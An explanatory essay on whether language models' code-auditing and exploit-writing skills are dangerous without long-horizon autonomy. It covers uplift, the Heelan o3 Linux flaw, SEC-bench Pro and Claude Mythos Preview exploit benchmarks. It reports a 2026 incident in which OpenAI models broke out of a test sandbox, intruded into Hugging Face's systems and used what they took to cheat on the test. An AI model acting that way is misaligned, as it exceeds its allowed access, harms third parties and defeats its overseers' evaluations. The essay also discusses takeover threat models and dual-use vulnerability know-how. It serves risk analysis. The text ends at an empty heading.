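# How the research strengths of language models can be dangerous without long-horizon autonomy

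## The claim and how to test it

Language models are AI systems that produce text, including computer code, in reply to written requests. Developers train them on very large collections of writing, and the leading models now write software, prove theorems and digest scientific papers faster than any person can. But a model that does excellent work on one kind of task may do poor work on another that looks no harder. Some safety researchers think that a model with strong scientific skills but little ability to pursue goals by itself would make a safe research assistant. Others answer that people can use those skills to cause harm, whatever the model would do on its own.

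### Uneven abilities and long-horizon autonomy

A model has an uneven profile when it is far above human level at some tasks and far below it at others. A chatbot might translate a forty-page lease in a minute and explain every clause, then give worse advice than a sensible friend on whether to take the flat. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes users getting a correct answer to one request and then a confident wrong answer to another that looks much the same. The word "jagged" recalls a 2023 field experiment with management consultants, in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI made people much better at some realistic tasks and worse at others that appeared similar.

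The unevenness is somewhat consistent across systems. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight abilities for each of several AI systems, and the abilities rank in much the same order for all of them. Factual knowledge, language and social understanding rank near the top, while planning actions and reasoning about means to an end rank near the bottom.

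Long-horizon autonomy is the ability to pursue a goal through many dependent steps, over hours to weeks, without human direction. Moving house, for example, requires someone to give notice, book a van and arrange the keys. If the van firm cancels three days before the move, they have to notice, find another firm and reschedule everything that depended on the old date. The difficulty lies in keeping track of the goal and recovering when something goes wrong, since no single step is hard.

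The usual measure of long-horizon autonomy comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the task length, in human expert time, at which the model succeeds at a given rate, such as 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports a time horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. Because the figure is in human time, it is a poor indication of how long the model itself runs. It is also only a rough guide to autonomy in general, since the tasks mostly involve software.

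Three levels of autonomy are enough to compare cases. In a single answer, the model gives one reply to one prompt. In a tool loop, it works on a bounded task with tools, for example by writing a program, running it, reading the error message and trying again. In a long campaign, it pursues a goal unaided through many stages. If a person consults a model every hour for six weeks, the project is long, but the model has still only given single answers.

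### The argument for safety, and the reply

Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu gave an early version of the hopeful view in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (August 2022). They wanted AI systems to take over more and more of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. They thought "narrower" systems with human-level skill in the relevant fields would be enough. They considered language models suitable because the models do not pursue goals of their own when first trained, and because many alignment tasks amount to writing and coding.

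Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, supply the other half. They expect any AI plan for taking control of humanity to be complex and to run over a long time, and one of the precautions they list is to make sure that an AI can plan only over a short horizon. Together the two halves give an argument in four steps:

1. To seize power or escape its developers' control, an AI system would have to carry out a long plan while people tried to stop it.
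2. Carrying out such a plan needs long-horizon autonomy.
3. Helping with research needs mainly other skills: coding, analysis and reading.
4. So a model with the research skills and without long-horizon autonomy would be a safe researcher.

The first two steps are plausible. A system that loses track of a task after two hours is unlikely to seize power. But a model that plans badly may still have goals, and its successor may plan well. Bengio and his co-authors rely on more than incompetence. They break agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances" (the range of actions open to a system), and argue that removing any one of these would deal with most of the risk of losing control. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, explains observations and estimates how probable an answer is. They design it to have no goals and very few affordances, however intelligent it becomes.

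The third step is less certain. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes empirical alignment work as writing code, running experiments, designing evaluations, and attacking systems to find their faults. Models are better at some of these tasks than others. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. So a model with only the desk skills may be a good assistant but not much of an independent researcher. Leike, Schulman and Wu also worried that the least capable models that could help with alignment research "might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned."

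Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion covers only harm that a model pursues by itself. A person who wants to hurt others already has a goal, and can work at it for months, buy equipment, and resume after each setback. But they often lack the expertise that the model has.

An AI system can be dangerous through loss of control, where it acts against people's wishes and they cannot stop it, or through misuse, where a person uses it to do harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned, for instance when it obediently helps a malicious user. Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right, but it is a mistake to conclude that a model is safe because it cannot take over. A model confined to single answers may pose almost no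 risk of a takeover and still give a poisoner the information they need.

Bengio and colleagues, the leading proponents of non-agentic AI, acknowledge in their 2025 paper that "further measures are needed to prevent misuse." They warn that a user could ask a Scientist AI, their proposed non-agentic system, to help design a biological weapon, improve an explosive or tailor propaganda to a particular electorate. A user could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next to reach some goal, doing that, and reporting what happened. A simple program can do the asking. Long-horizon autonomy can therefore come from outside the model, so it is a property of the model, software and people together.

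They propose a guardrail, a copy of the system that estimates how likely a question or answer is to lead to harm and withholds the answer if that likelihood is above some threshold. They add that technical measures will not be enough without laws and treaties.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the later and more mathematical case, argues that under stated assumptions its training method is very unlikely to produce a predictor that does serious harm through hidden goals. Like the earlier case, it does not cover deliberate misuse of an honest predictor. LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, repeats this limit in its public summary, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), and adds that the argument does not by itself cover larger agentic systems built on the predictor. Honesty gives no protection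 against malicious users, because they want accurate answers as much as scientists do.

### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that research skills are dangerous without long-horizon autonomy has several versions, and it is easy to take evidence for a weak version as evidence for a strong one.

The version of the claim worth testing is about uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with a model than with the best alternative, usually the internet. Hardly anyone would deny the weakest version, that a model without long-horizon autonomy can add to harm at all, since a public library can too. If a model only repeats what a search engine would have found in ten minutes, its uplift is close to zero, however alarming the text looks.

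A stronger version of the claim is that such a model can contribute to catastrophic harm, meaning deaths on a very large scale or the failure of systems a whole country depends on. This version needs much more evidence. CSIS points out that a model may explain uranium enrichment without supplying centrifuges or fissile material. In biology, good performance on written tasks has not always carried over to laboratory work. A laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect of mid-2025 models on whether participants completed a multistage procedure.

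The last version of the claim is that the skills that make a model useful for research are the same ones that make it dangerous. Such skills are called dual-use because they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. If the claim is true, a developer cannot remove the danger without making the model less useful for research. If it is false, the developer might be able to remove the model's knowledge of pathogens, for example, and leave its statistics and programming skills intact. Whether the claim is true does not depend on how severe the harm could be, since even skills that could cause a catastrophe might be easy to separate from the useful ones.

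Leike described a version of this overlap in a March 2022 post, which *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* quotes. Leike observed that most of the time spent on empirical alignment research resembles time spent on ordinary machine-learning research. A system that could do alignment research would therefore probably speed up machine-learning research too. Leike was concerned with the pace of AI progress, not weapons, but the problem has the same structure.

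Software security is the plainest case of dual use, because defenders and attackers both have to find a flaw before they can repair it or use it to break in. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that could let someone make it do what its owner forbids. A proof of concept is an input that shows a vulnerability is real, for instance by crashing the program, without giving an attacker control. An exploit is code that uses a vulnerability to gain control or access. Defenders do benefit from AI that can find flaws. In a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, AI systems found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and produced 11 patches, according to CSIS. Evidence is needed to show how far the overlap between defensive and offensive skills extends beyond finding flaws, to writing exploits and to other sciences.

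### Why help matters most at the weakest step

Harmful projects usually have several steps, and all of them have to work. The following example is invented, and so are its numbers. A thief wants to steal money from a company through its computers. Without AI, the thief has a 90% chance of learning what software the company runs, a 50% chance of then finding a vulnerability in it, a 5% chance of turning that vulnerability into a working exploit, and an 80% chance of getting the money out without being caught. If each figure is the chance of success once the earlier steps have worked, the chance of success overall is their product:

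0.9 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.018, or 1.8%.

Now give the thief a model that helps with some steps and not with others.

| Help from the model | Chance of overall success | Compared with no help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 1 |
| Learning what software the company runs: 90% becomes 100% | 2.0% | 1.1 times |
| Finding a vulnerability: 50% becomes 100% | 3.6% | 2 times |
| Writing the exploit: 5% becomes 50% | 18% | 10 times |
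| Every step except the exploit becomes certain | 5% | 2.8 times |

Multiplying the chance of success at one step by some factor multiplies the overall chance by the same factor, and a step with probability *p* can improve by a factor of at most 1/*p*. That limit is 1.1 for the easiest step in the table and 20 for the exploit. Imperfect help at the weakest step raises the overall chance more than perfect help at all the other steps. The last row shows an equally important but reassuring case, in which the model cannot help with the hardest step. The overall chance then cannot exceed the chance at that step, however good the model is at the others. A model with very uneven abilities could therefore be nearly harmless or very dangerous in the same project, depending on which steps it is good at.

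If the thief can make ten separate attempts at the exploit, each with a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and the chance that the whole project succeeds rises to about 14%. This probably overstates the thief's chances, because someone who fails for lack of knowledge tends to keep failing for the same reason. Still, it shows how much persistence can add, and why even an unreliable model can be useful to a patient person who can tell which of its answers work without much time or expense. Testing an exploit on one's own copy of a program can take minutes, whereas a failed experiment with living cells can take weeks and use up materials.

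The weakest step differs from person to person. CSIS describes this using ladders and gates. A gate is the point at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor, and its height represents difficulty, not the severity of the outcome. The ladder is the actor's money, expertise, materials, staff and access. A state or a well-equipped laboratory already has most of its ladder, while a novice has a few rungs. A model adds some of the missing rungs, so the same model may get a trained virologist past a gate but leave a novice far below it.

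The ladder picture is useful for comparing actors, but it can mislead by suggesting that every bit of help brings an actor closer to causing harm. When harm requires a chain of steps, a great deal of help may change almost nothing while one step remains out of reach. CSIS's definition avoids this problem by counting an impressive skill as dangerous only if it loosens a real constraint on an actor along a believable route to harm. An evaluation should therefore name the bottleneck that the model removes.

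### Which systems the claim now concerns

The leading models of late 2026 have considerable autonomy. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported new measurements of public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, says that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

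Measurements from everyday work give lower figures. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) relays OpenAI's finding that its agents complete 46% of delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares company data with time horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap is not very surprising, because benchmark tasks are tidier than real ones. Even by the lower figures, the systems sometimes complete hours of human work by themselves.

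Lack of autonomy is therefore no longer a reason to consider the best current models safe as researchers. The argument now applies to three other groups: older models such as o3, designs that deliberately leave out agency, such as Scientist AI, and restricted deployments, in which a company takes a capable model and withholds its tools, keeps its sessions short or has a person approve each step. Restricted deployments may matter most in practice, because companies can adopt them immediately. How much safety they add depends on how much harm people could do with the model's remaining skills.

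### Four questions for each case

Reports of dangerous AI often mix what a model did, what people did around it and what might have happened next. Four questions help separate these.

- Which skill did the model use? Reading code, proving a theorem and planning an experiment are different abilities, and a case about one is weak evidence about the others.
- How much autonomy did the system have? Only single answers and tool loops bear directly on the claim.
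- What did people supply? They may have contributed the goal, the materials, the persistence or the judgment about which outputs to keep. Where experts did all this, the case says little about novices.
- What harm did anyone show, and what harm did they infer? A working exploit, a written protocol and a high test score each leave a different distance to an injured person or a stolen database.

An incident from July 2026 shows why the answers matter. CSIS recounts that during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The models used their skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. People supplied the test and its objective, and the harm was a real intrusion into a company's systems.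 But the models went through many stages without direction, which makes it a long campaign. So although the incident is strong evidence that AI systems can be dangerous, it provides almost no evidence about what a model could do without long-horizon autonomy.

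## Finding software flaws by reading code

In May 2025 a language model found a previously unknown vulnerability in the Linux operating system just by reading the code. Sean Heelan (2025), a security researcher, describes the discovery in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*. Heelan sent OpenAI's o3 a written request containing the code, and o3 replied with a report. The model had no tools, could not run the code, and kept no memory of earlier requests. This is an unusually clear example of a single answer, the lowest of the three levels of autonomy.

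### A flaw in Linux's file-sharing code

The flaw was in ksmbd, a part of the Linux kernel that lets a computer share files over a network. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls the whole machine, so a mistake there can be serious. *CVE-2025-37899*, the flaw's entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, links to Heelan's post and to the kernel developers' fixes.

Security researchers call this kind of mistake a use-after-free, because the program keeps using a piece of memory after freeing it for other uses. In ksmbd, two network connections can share one login session, which points to a record of who the user is. When one connection logged off, ksmbd freed the memory holding that record, even if the other connection was in the middle of a request and still needed it. By the time the other connection used that memory, it might hold different data, and an attacker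 can sometimes exploit this to corrupt the kernel.

No single line of the code looks wrong. The logoff routine frees the record and then clears the pointer to it, as a careful programmer would. To find the flaw, a reader has to know that two connections can share a session and notice that nothing makes one wait for the other. Heelan believed this was the first public account of a model finding a flaw of that kind.

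Finding this flaw takes reasoning about code but very little persistence. The reader has all the relevant code at once, so they don't need to sustain a plan for days or recover from setbacks. Heelan had earlier found a similar flaw in ksmbd by hand, and estimated that walking a colleague through it would take ten minutes.

### How often o3 was right

Heelan only meant to test whether o3 could find a flaw that Heelan already knew about. This flaw was also a use-after-free, in the code that handles logins. Heelan gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code and made the same request 100 times, since a model's answers can vary. In 8 runs o3 found the known flaw, and in 66 it concluded that there was none. The other 28 reports were false alarms. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and the older Sonnet 3.5 never found it.

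The three counts for o3 add up to 102, so either one of them is slightly off or some runs produced more than one report. By these counts, 8 of 36 reports were true, or 22%.

Heelan then gave o3 much more of ksmbd, about 12,000 lines, and ran the request another 100 times. Only one run found the known flaw, but another report described the logoff flaw, which was new to Heelan. Heelan put the signal-to-noise ratio in this larger test at about 1 to 50.

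If each run has probability *p* of finding an unknown flaw, all *n* runs miss with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, as with the thief's repeated attempts at an exploit. A 95% chance of at least one success therefore requires *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) runs, rounded up.

| Model and amount of code | Hits in 100 runs | Runs for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| o3, 3,300 lines | 8 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, 3,300 lines | 3 | 99 |
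| o3, 12,000 lines | 1 | 299 |

These figures are rough. With 8 hits in 100 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.5% to 15%, so the number of runs needed could be between 19 and 85. With a single hit in 100, it could be anywhere from about 55 to more than 10,000.

Still, at the rates in the first row, 36 runs on the smaller extract would produce about 13 reports, of which about three would be true, and an expert could probably read them all in a day. A model that is wrong most of the time can therefore find a flaw quite dependably if a person or a script runs it enough times. Repetition helps only if the model has some skill to begin with, though, and a hundred runs of Sonnet 3.5 did not find the flaw.

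### What the expert contributed

Heelan did much of the work. Heelan chose ksmbd and gave o3 the code for one command's routine, every function it calls to a depth of three, and the code that opens and closes connections. A depth of three was needed to include the known flaw. Heelan asked o3 to look for use-after-free flaws, explained what ksmbd does and where attacks might come from, and urged it to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm. Heelan had not tested whether any of this helped, and compared writing it to "saying a prayer". Afterwards Heelan read the reports and recognised that one described a new flaw. It helped that this flaw involved the same user record as the old one.

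Which code a model is given greatly affects whether it finds a flaw. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a test of five models on two flaws that Anthropic had publicised as discoveries of Claude Mythos Preview. One was in FreeBSD, another operating system. Given the whole file, GPT-5.4 identified the faulty function and how the flaw worked in 2 of 8 runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 never did so as its main finding. Given only the faulty function, both succeeded in all 8 runs. Semgrep has an interest in this result because it sells tools that pick out suspicious code, but Heelan's drop from 8 hits to 1 is consistent with it. Supplying only the faulty function also makes the test a little too easy, because a real searcher would not know which function was faulty and would have to ask about the healthy ones too and deal with the resulting false alarms.

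Software can do much of the work of choosing which code a model reads. Heelan deliberately selected code by a rule that a program could follow. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) used an open-source scanner that automates the whole process. Simple pattern matching picks out files that look risky, a model investigates them, and the same model rechecks its findings. They ran the scanner on a production system with about 150 candidate files. The system's flaws were not public at the time.

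They also measured how much a carefully written prompt helps. When simply asked to look for vulnerabilities, GPT-5.5 found an average of 80 security flaws per run. With a detailed prompt that listed types of flaw and gave advice on avoiding false alarms, it found 86.5. The same change raised the average for GLM-5.1, a weaker model, from 30.5 to 71.5. Since the detailed prompt helped the stronger model much less, the expertise Heelan put into the request in 2025 probably matters less with newer models.

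o3 helped someone who was already good at finding flaws, so the case doesn't show that a novice could have done what Heelan did. A novice with the same report might not have been able to tell it from the false alarms around it. Heelan concluded that o3 makes expert researchers more productive and is not about to replace them.

### What a tool loop adds

As Heelan used it, o3 could only argue that a flaw existed, whereas a model in a tool loop can check by trying to trigger the flaw. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SEC-bench Pro*, a set of 344 real vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and in V8 and SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engines that run the code on web pages in Chrome and Firefox.

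For each task, the model receives the source code, the names of the files to examine, the type of flaw and the type of crash to expect, but not the location of the flaw or an input that triggers it. It has 90 minutes to produce a proof of concept. The instructions forbid fuzzing, in which a program feeds the software huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see what breaks, so success should depend on understanding the code.

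The best system in the original study, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex software, solved 201 of the 344 tasks, or 58%. It solved 77% of the Linux tasks but fewer than half of those in either browser engine, where an input has to put the engine into an obscure internal state to trigger the flaw. On average it took 20 to 30 minutes per task and tested its inputs 9 to 18 times. Each solved task cost about $19. Claude Opus 4.6 finished only 136 tasks within the time limit but solved 99 of them.

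Lee and colleagues call these tasks long-horizon because they can involve hundreds of actions. Here they count as tool loops, since a person sets the target, the type of flaw and the time limit, and the work ends with one crashing input. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because METR's time horizons measure human time and a human expert might need days for some of the harder tasks. SEC-bench Pro is therefore weaker evidence than Heelan's experiment of what a model can do without long-horizon autonomy, although it is stronger evidence of skill.

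When a benchmark is built from published flaws, its answers are public too. In early runs with internet access, some agents looked up the original repair or crashing input, so Lee and colleagues reran the Linux tests offline, though they could not remove anything the models had learned about the flaws in training.

However, the test runs also found two flaws in V8 that nobody had reported, so the models could not have remembered them. The discoveries were a by-product of running every input on the latest version of the software as well as the old one. A crash in the latest version could mean a flaw that no one had fixed. One of the flaws let an input bypass V8's sandbox, which is meant to contain memory damage. Lee and colleagues developed that proof of concept until they could run code of their choice, and Google paid a $20,000 bounty for it. V8's developers have fixed both flaws. The runs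 also found a flaw in SpiderMonkey, but someone else had already reported it.

Scores on SEC-bench Pro have risen quickly since. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 85.4% for that model and 79.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's set-up seems somewhat more favourable than the original one, because OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.5 is 63.1%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. The fair comparison is therefore between OpenAI's own figures, which rose from 63% for GPT-5.5 to 85% for GPT-6 Astra.

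Attackers and defenders could find flaws before language models, and fuzzing is the obvious alternative, but it misses some. Galea Curmi and Wilde mention a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database, that Google's researchers found with a model equipped with tools after extensive fuzzing had missed it. Heelan considered language models closer to a human code auditor than to a fuzzer. Models can apparently find some flaws that fuzzing, the best earlier automated method, does not, and this is the kind of evidence needed to show uplift.

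### Why false alarms give attackers little trouble

At least three quarters of o3's reports on the smaller extract were wrong. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) calls leading models "unusable" in production security work because every false alarm needs costly manual review. It reports false positive rates between 15% and 46% for these models. The paper also promotes its own specialised model, which has a rate of 9.7%.

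The complaint is reasonable for defenders, who must check every report or risk leaving a real flaw unfixed. An attacker needs only one flaw they can exploit, so they can discard any report they can't confirm quickly.

Checking can also be automatic. When a flaw involves misuse of memory, developers can build the software with a detector that stops the program and records what happened as soon as the misuse occurs. Nobody has to read the model's report unless its proof of concept sets off the detector. Heelan told a sceptical commenter that "it doesn't matter if the LLM generates 99% nonsense" as long as there is some way to verify the results.

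GPT-5.5 produced crashes on 58 of the V8 tasks in SEC-bench Pro, but in 9 of them the crash did not come from the flaw the task was about. Counting every crash as a success would therefore overstate how often the model found the intended flaw. An attacker, however, could benefit from finding any real flaw they could use, even if it wasn't the one they were looking for.

The reply has limits, because many flaws never cause a crash. The largest groups of security flaws that Galea Curmi and Wilde catalogued let an attacker get around a system's rules or make a server send requests where it should not. Someone has to devise a separate test for flaws like these, such as checking whether one customer can open another's files. Flaws that depend on timing, including the one Heelan found, may crash a program only occasionally. An attacker needs more expertise or patience in these cases.

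False alarms have also become less common. Galea Curmi and Wilde tested 24 combinations of model and software, and had each model recheck its own findings. After the recheck, between 5.5% and 34.5% of the security reports were false or remained unconfirmed. Heelan's o3 did not recheck its findings, and the code was different, so comparing the two results gives only a rough measure of progress. The recheck also discarded roughly a tenth of the genuine findings. The cost per security flaw ranged from about a cent to $2.90.

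Newer models still miss many flaws. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* reports that roughly 70% to 90% of what most of the tested models flag is real, but that several of them find less than a fifth of the flaws present. That is too few for a defender who wants to fix every flaw, but it may be enough for an attacker, who doesn't need to find them all.

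### Why code review draws on the same skill

A programmer reviewing a colleague's code and an attacker looking for a way in both ask what could happen to each piece of data, whether the code handles it, and what follows if it doesn't. The rule Galea Curmi and Wilde use to classify mistakes shows this overlap. They count a mistake as a security flaw if input from an outsider can trigger it and crash the program, and as an ordinary bug if only a badly written internal settings file can cause the same crash. The same mistake in the code can therefore fall into either category, depending on who can reach it.

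Their scanner reports security flaws and ordinary bugs in one pass. Across all the combinations, it found 265 distinct security flaws and 511 bugs. Combinations that found more security flaws generally found more bugs too, with a correlation of about 0.67 between their published averages. Some of that correlation may only reflect how readily a model reports anything. GPT-5.5 averaged 86.5 security flaws and 26 bugs per run, while Claude Opus 5 averaged 76.5 and 137.5. Models evidently differ in what they detect or report, but no model in the study was good at finding security flaws and very poor at finding bugs.

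Repairing a flaw draws on the same understanding as finding it. Heelan had proposed a fix for the login flaw that cleared the pointer after freeing the record. Heelan realised that this was inadequate after reading o3's report on the logoff code, which already cleared the pointer and was still vulnerable. In some of its earlier reports on the login flaw, o3 had made the same mistake, but in others it had noted that clearing the pointer would not be enough. A developer who read the better reports would have written a better fix, while an attacker would have learned from them that the obvious fix left the code vulnerable.

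AI developers distinguish between finding a flaw and exploiting it. Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, a gap that Claude Mythos Preview largely closed. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it said the public version would help with secure code review and patching but refuse to write proof-of-concept exploits, though it planned to loosen this restriction for defenders. Users can therefore still ask the model to find flaws in code, whether or not they intend to fix them. The restriction mainly hinders people who can neither write an exploit themselves nor get one from another model. Some of those other models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. In Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026), one such model, GLM 5.2, was given only a prompt and found flaws in the rules about which users may see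 which data, at about 17 cents per flaw.

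## Claude Mythos Preview and the writing of exploits

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could write working exploits, and said it had no plans to release it to the public. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes about a month of tests by the company's own researchers. At a user's request, the model found previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser and then exploited them. Heelan's experiment with o3 had ended with a report of a flaw, which an expert would have had to turn into a break-in. A model that also writes the exploit does work that has long depended on scarce expertise.

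### How much help the model had

The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment without internet access. They gave the model a paragraph that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and repeated this until it found one or gave up. For a large program, it first rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting flaws. The researchers then started a separate copy of the model on each file, beginning with the highest-rated. Another copy checked the reports and filtered out trivial ones.

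People did much less here than Heelan did, since nobody had to select the code or name the type of flaw. Carlini and colleagues say the model found almost all the flaws without help after the first request. One was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD that lets anyone on the internet take over a server running its file-sharing service. The model scanned hundreds of files over several hours and then delivered a working exploit. An outside security company had shown that the older Claude Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with a person guiding it.

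Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. That would be a large uplift for a novice. But this is an anecdote, and they don't report how many engineers tried or how often the model failed.

Experts contributed more to some of the most alarming demonstrations. The model built the first stage of several browser attacks alone, and the researchers then worked with it to make them more serious. One resulting web page gives an attacker control of a visitor's operating system. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who complained that the human role was unclear, which is fair for these cases. Outsiders could not check most of the results because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic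 withheld the details.

The model found Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but even after several thousand scans it could not exploit any of them, because the kernel has several layers of defence. Its successful Linux exploits all require the attacker to already have an ordinary account on the machine.

### From a crash to control

An exploit is harder to write than a proof of concept, because the program has to go wrong in a way that the attacker controls. Modern systems make this difficult by randomising where code and data sit in memory, so an attacker who can overwrite something may not know what they are overwriting. They also isolate risky parts of a program in a sandbox. A single flaw often allows only one forbidden action, such as reading a piece of memory. Mythos Preview therefore combined two, three and sometimes four Linux flaws, using one to find where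 kernel data was stored and another to change it.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on two academic benchmarks. ExploitBench uses 41 repaired flaws in Chrome's V8 engine and divides the work of exploiting them into 16 capabilities that software can check automatically. Every model could trigger the flaws, but only Mythos Preview could reliably escape V8's sandbox. It ran code of its choice for 21 of the 41 flaws. Only one other model did this, for two flaws, using a proprietary set-up. ExploitGym covers 898 flaws and allows two hours for each, with some defences switched off. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them and Opus 4.6 exploited 15.

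In the most widely quoted comparison, Opus 4.6 turned crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine into exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. *Firefox 147*, a summary of Anthropic's technical report on the model, gives the number of attempts as 250, so the success rates were 0.8% and 72.4%. But with the two most easily exploited flaws removed, the rate for Mythos Preview was 4.4%.

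The model made 250 attempts, five for each of 50 kinds of crash. Two flaws could account for so many successes only if the model often switched to them after starting from other crashes. That would not matter to an attacker, but it means that the model exploited far fewer than 181 different flaws. The test also left out the browser's outer sandbox, so these exploits alone would not have taken over a user's computer.

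### Why success can jump

The chances of success at each step multiply, as in the thief's project, so a modest improvement at every step can greatly change the final result. To use invented numbers, suppose that causing a crash takes two steps and writing an exploit takes ten, and that a model has the same chance of success at every step.

| Success at each step | Crash (2 steps) | Exploit (10 steps) |
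|---|---|---|
| 70% | 49% | 3% |
| 80% | 64% | 11% |
| 90% | 81% | 35% |
| 95% | 90% | 60% |

From the first row to the last, the chance of a crash nearly doubles, while the chance of an exploit rises about twentyfold. Real steps differ in difficulty, so a jump can also happen because a model learns to do one step that it had always failed before. Escaping V8's sandbox looks like such a step.

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues gave models published patches for Firefox and Windows and asked them to identify the flaw each patch fixed, cause a crash and then write an exploit. Each figure below is the number of flaws on which a model succeeded at least once in three attempts.

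| Task | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox crash, 18 flaws | 11 | 14 |
| Firefox exploit | 2 | 8 |
| Windows crash, 21 flaws | 15 | 18 |
| Windows exploit | 0 | 8 |

The models were about equally good at causing crashes but differed widely in their ability to write exploits. Opus 4.8's score of zero on Windows is a little misleading, because in several attempts it had worked out how to read and write kernel memory and where to find things there, but could not combine these into a working exploit.

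Scores on difficult hacking tasks had risen sharply before Mythos Preview existed. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, gives leading models private tasks written by experts. The hard ones require a model to chain several vulnerabilities together, work out an undocumented network protocol, or reason about an unfamiliar encryption scheme. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that success on the hard tasks stayed near zero until mid-2025 and reached about 60% late that year. Because the tasks are private, the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. However, the scores are averages over the best models at each time, and the software around those models also changed, so not all of the rise comes from the models.

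A score near zero is therefore weak evidence that a model is far from dangerous. Evaluators learn more by checking how many of the intermediate steps the model can already do, as ExploitBench does.

### A long tool loop

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that Mythos Preview is "extremely autonomous" (*Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026). If the exploits depended on that autonomy, they would be little evidence of what a model without it could do.

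Most of the measured results needed only a model calling tools in a loop. In ExploitGym, the model received the flaw and had two hours to exploit it. In the Firefox tests by Xiao and colleagues, the first exploit took just under an hour. Even one of the more elaborate Linux exploits, which combined several known flaws, took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Searching for new flaws took more computing. About a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost just under $20,000, but the runs were separate, and no copy of the model had to keep up a plan across them.

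Still, the model worked in long tool loops. Professional testers told Anthropic that some exploits it wrote in hours would have taken them weeks, so the tasks are very long by METR's measure. Carlini and colleagues also partly attribute the new ability to better autonomy. The results are good evidence about models that can work on a bounded problem for a few hours, but weak evidence about models limited to single answers.

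Two other findings suggest that exploit writing does not depend on autonomy over days or weeks. Opus 4.6 exploited the FreeBSD flaw when a person guided it. The models that reached about 60% on Irregular's hard tasks were still poor at long operations. Irregular found that they could write correct commands and suggest sensible next steps, but tended to lose track of the network they were attacking and to get stuck when a route failed. A real attacker must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, as Xiao and colleagues note, but a criminal group can do those parts itself.

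### Where the ability came from

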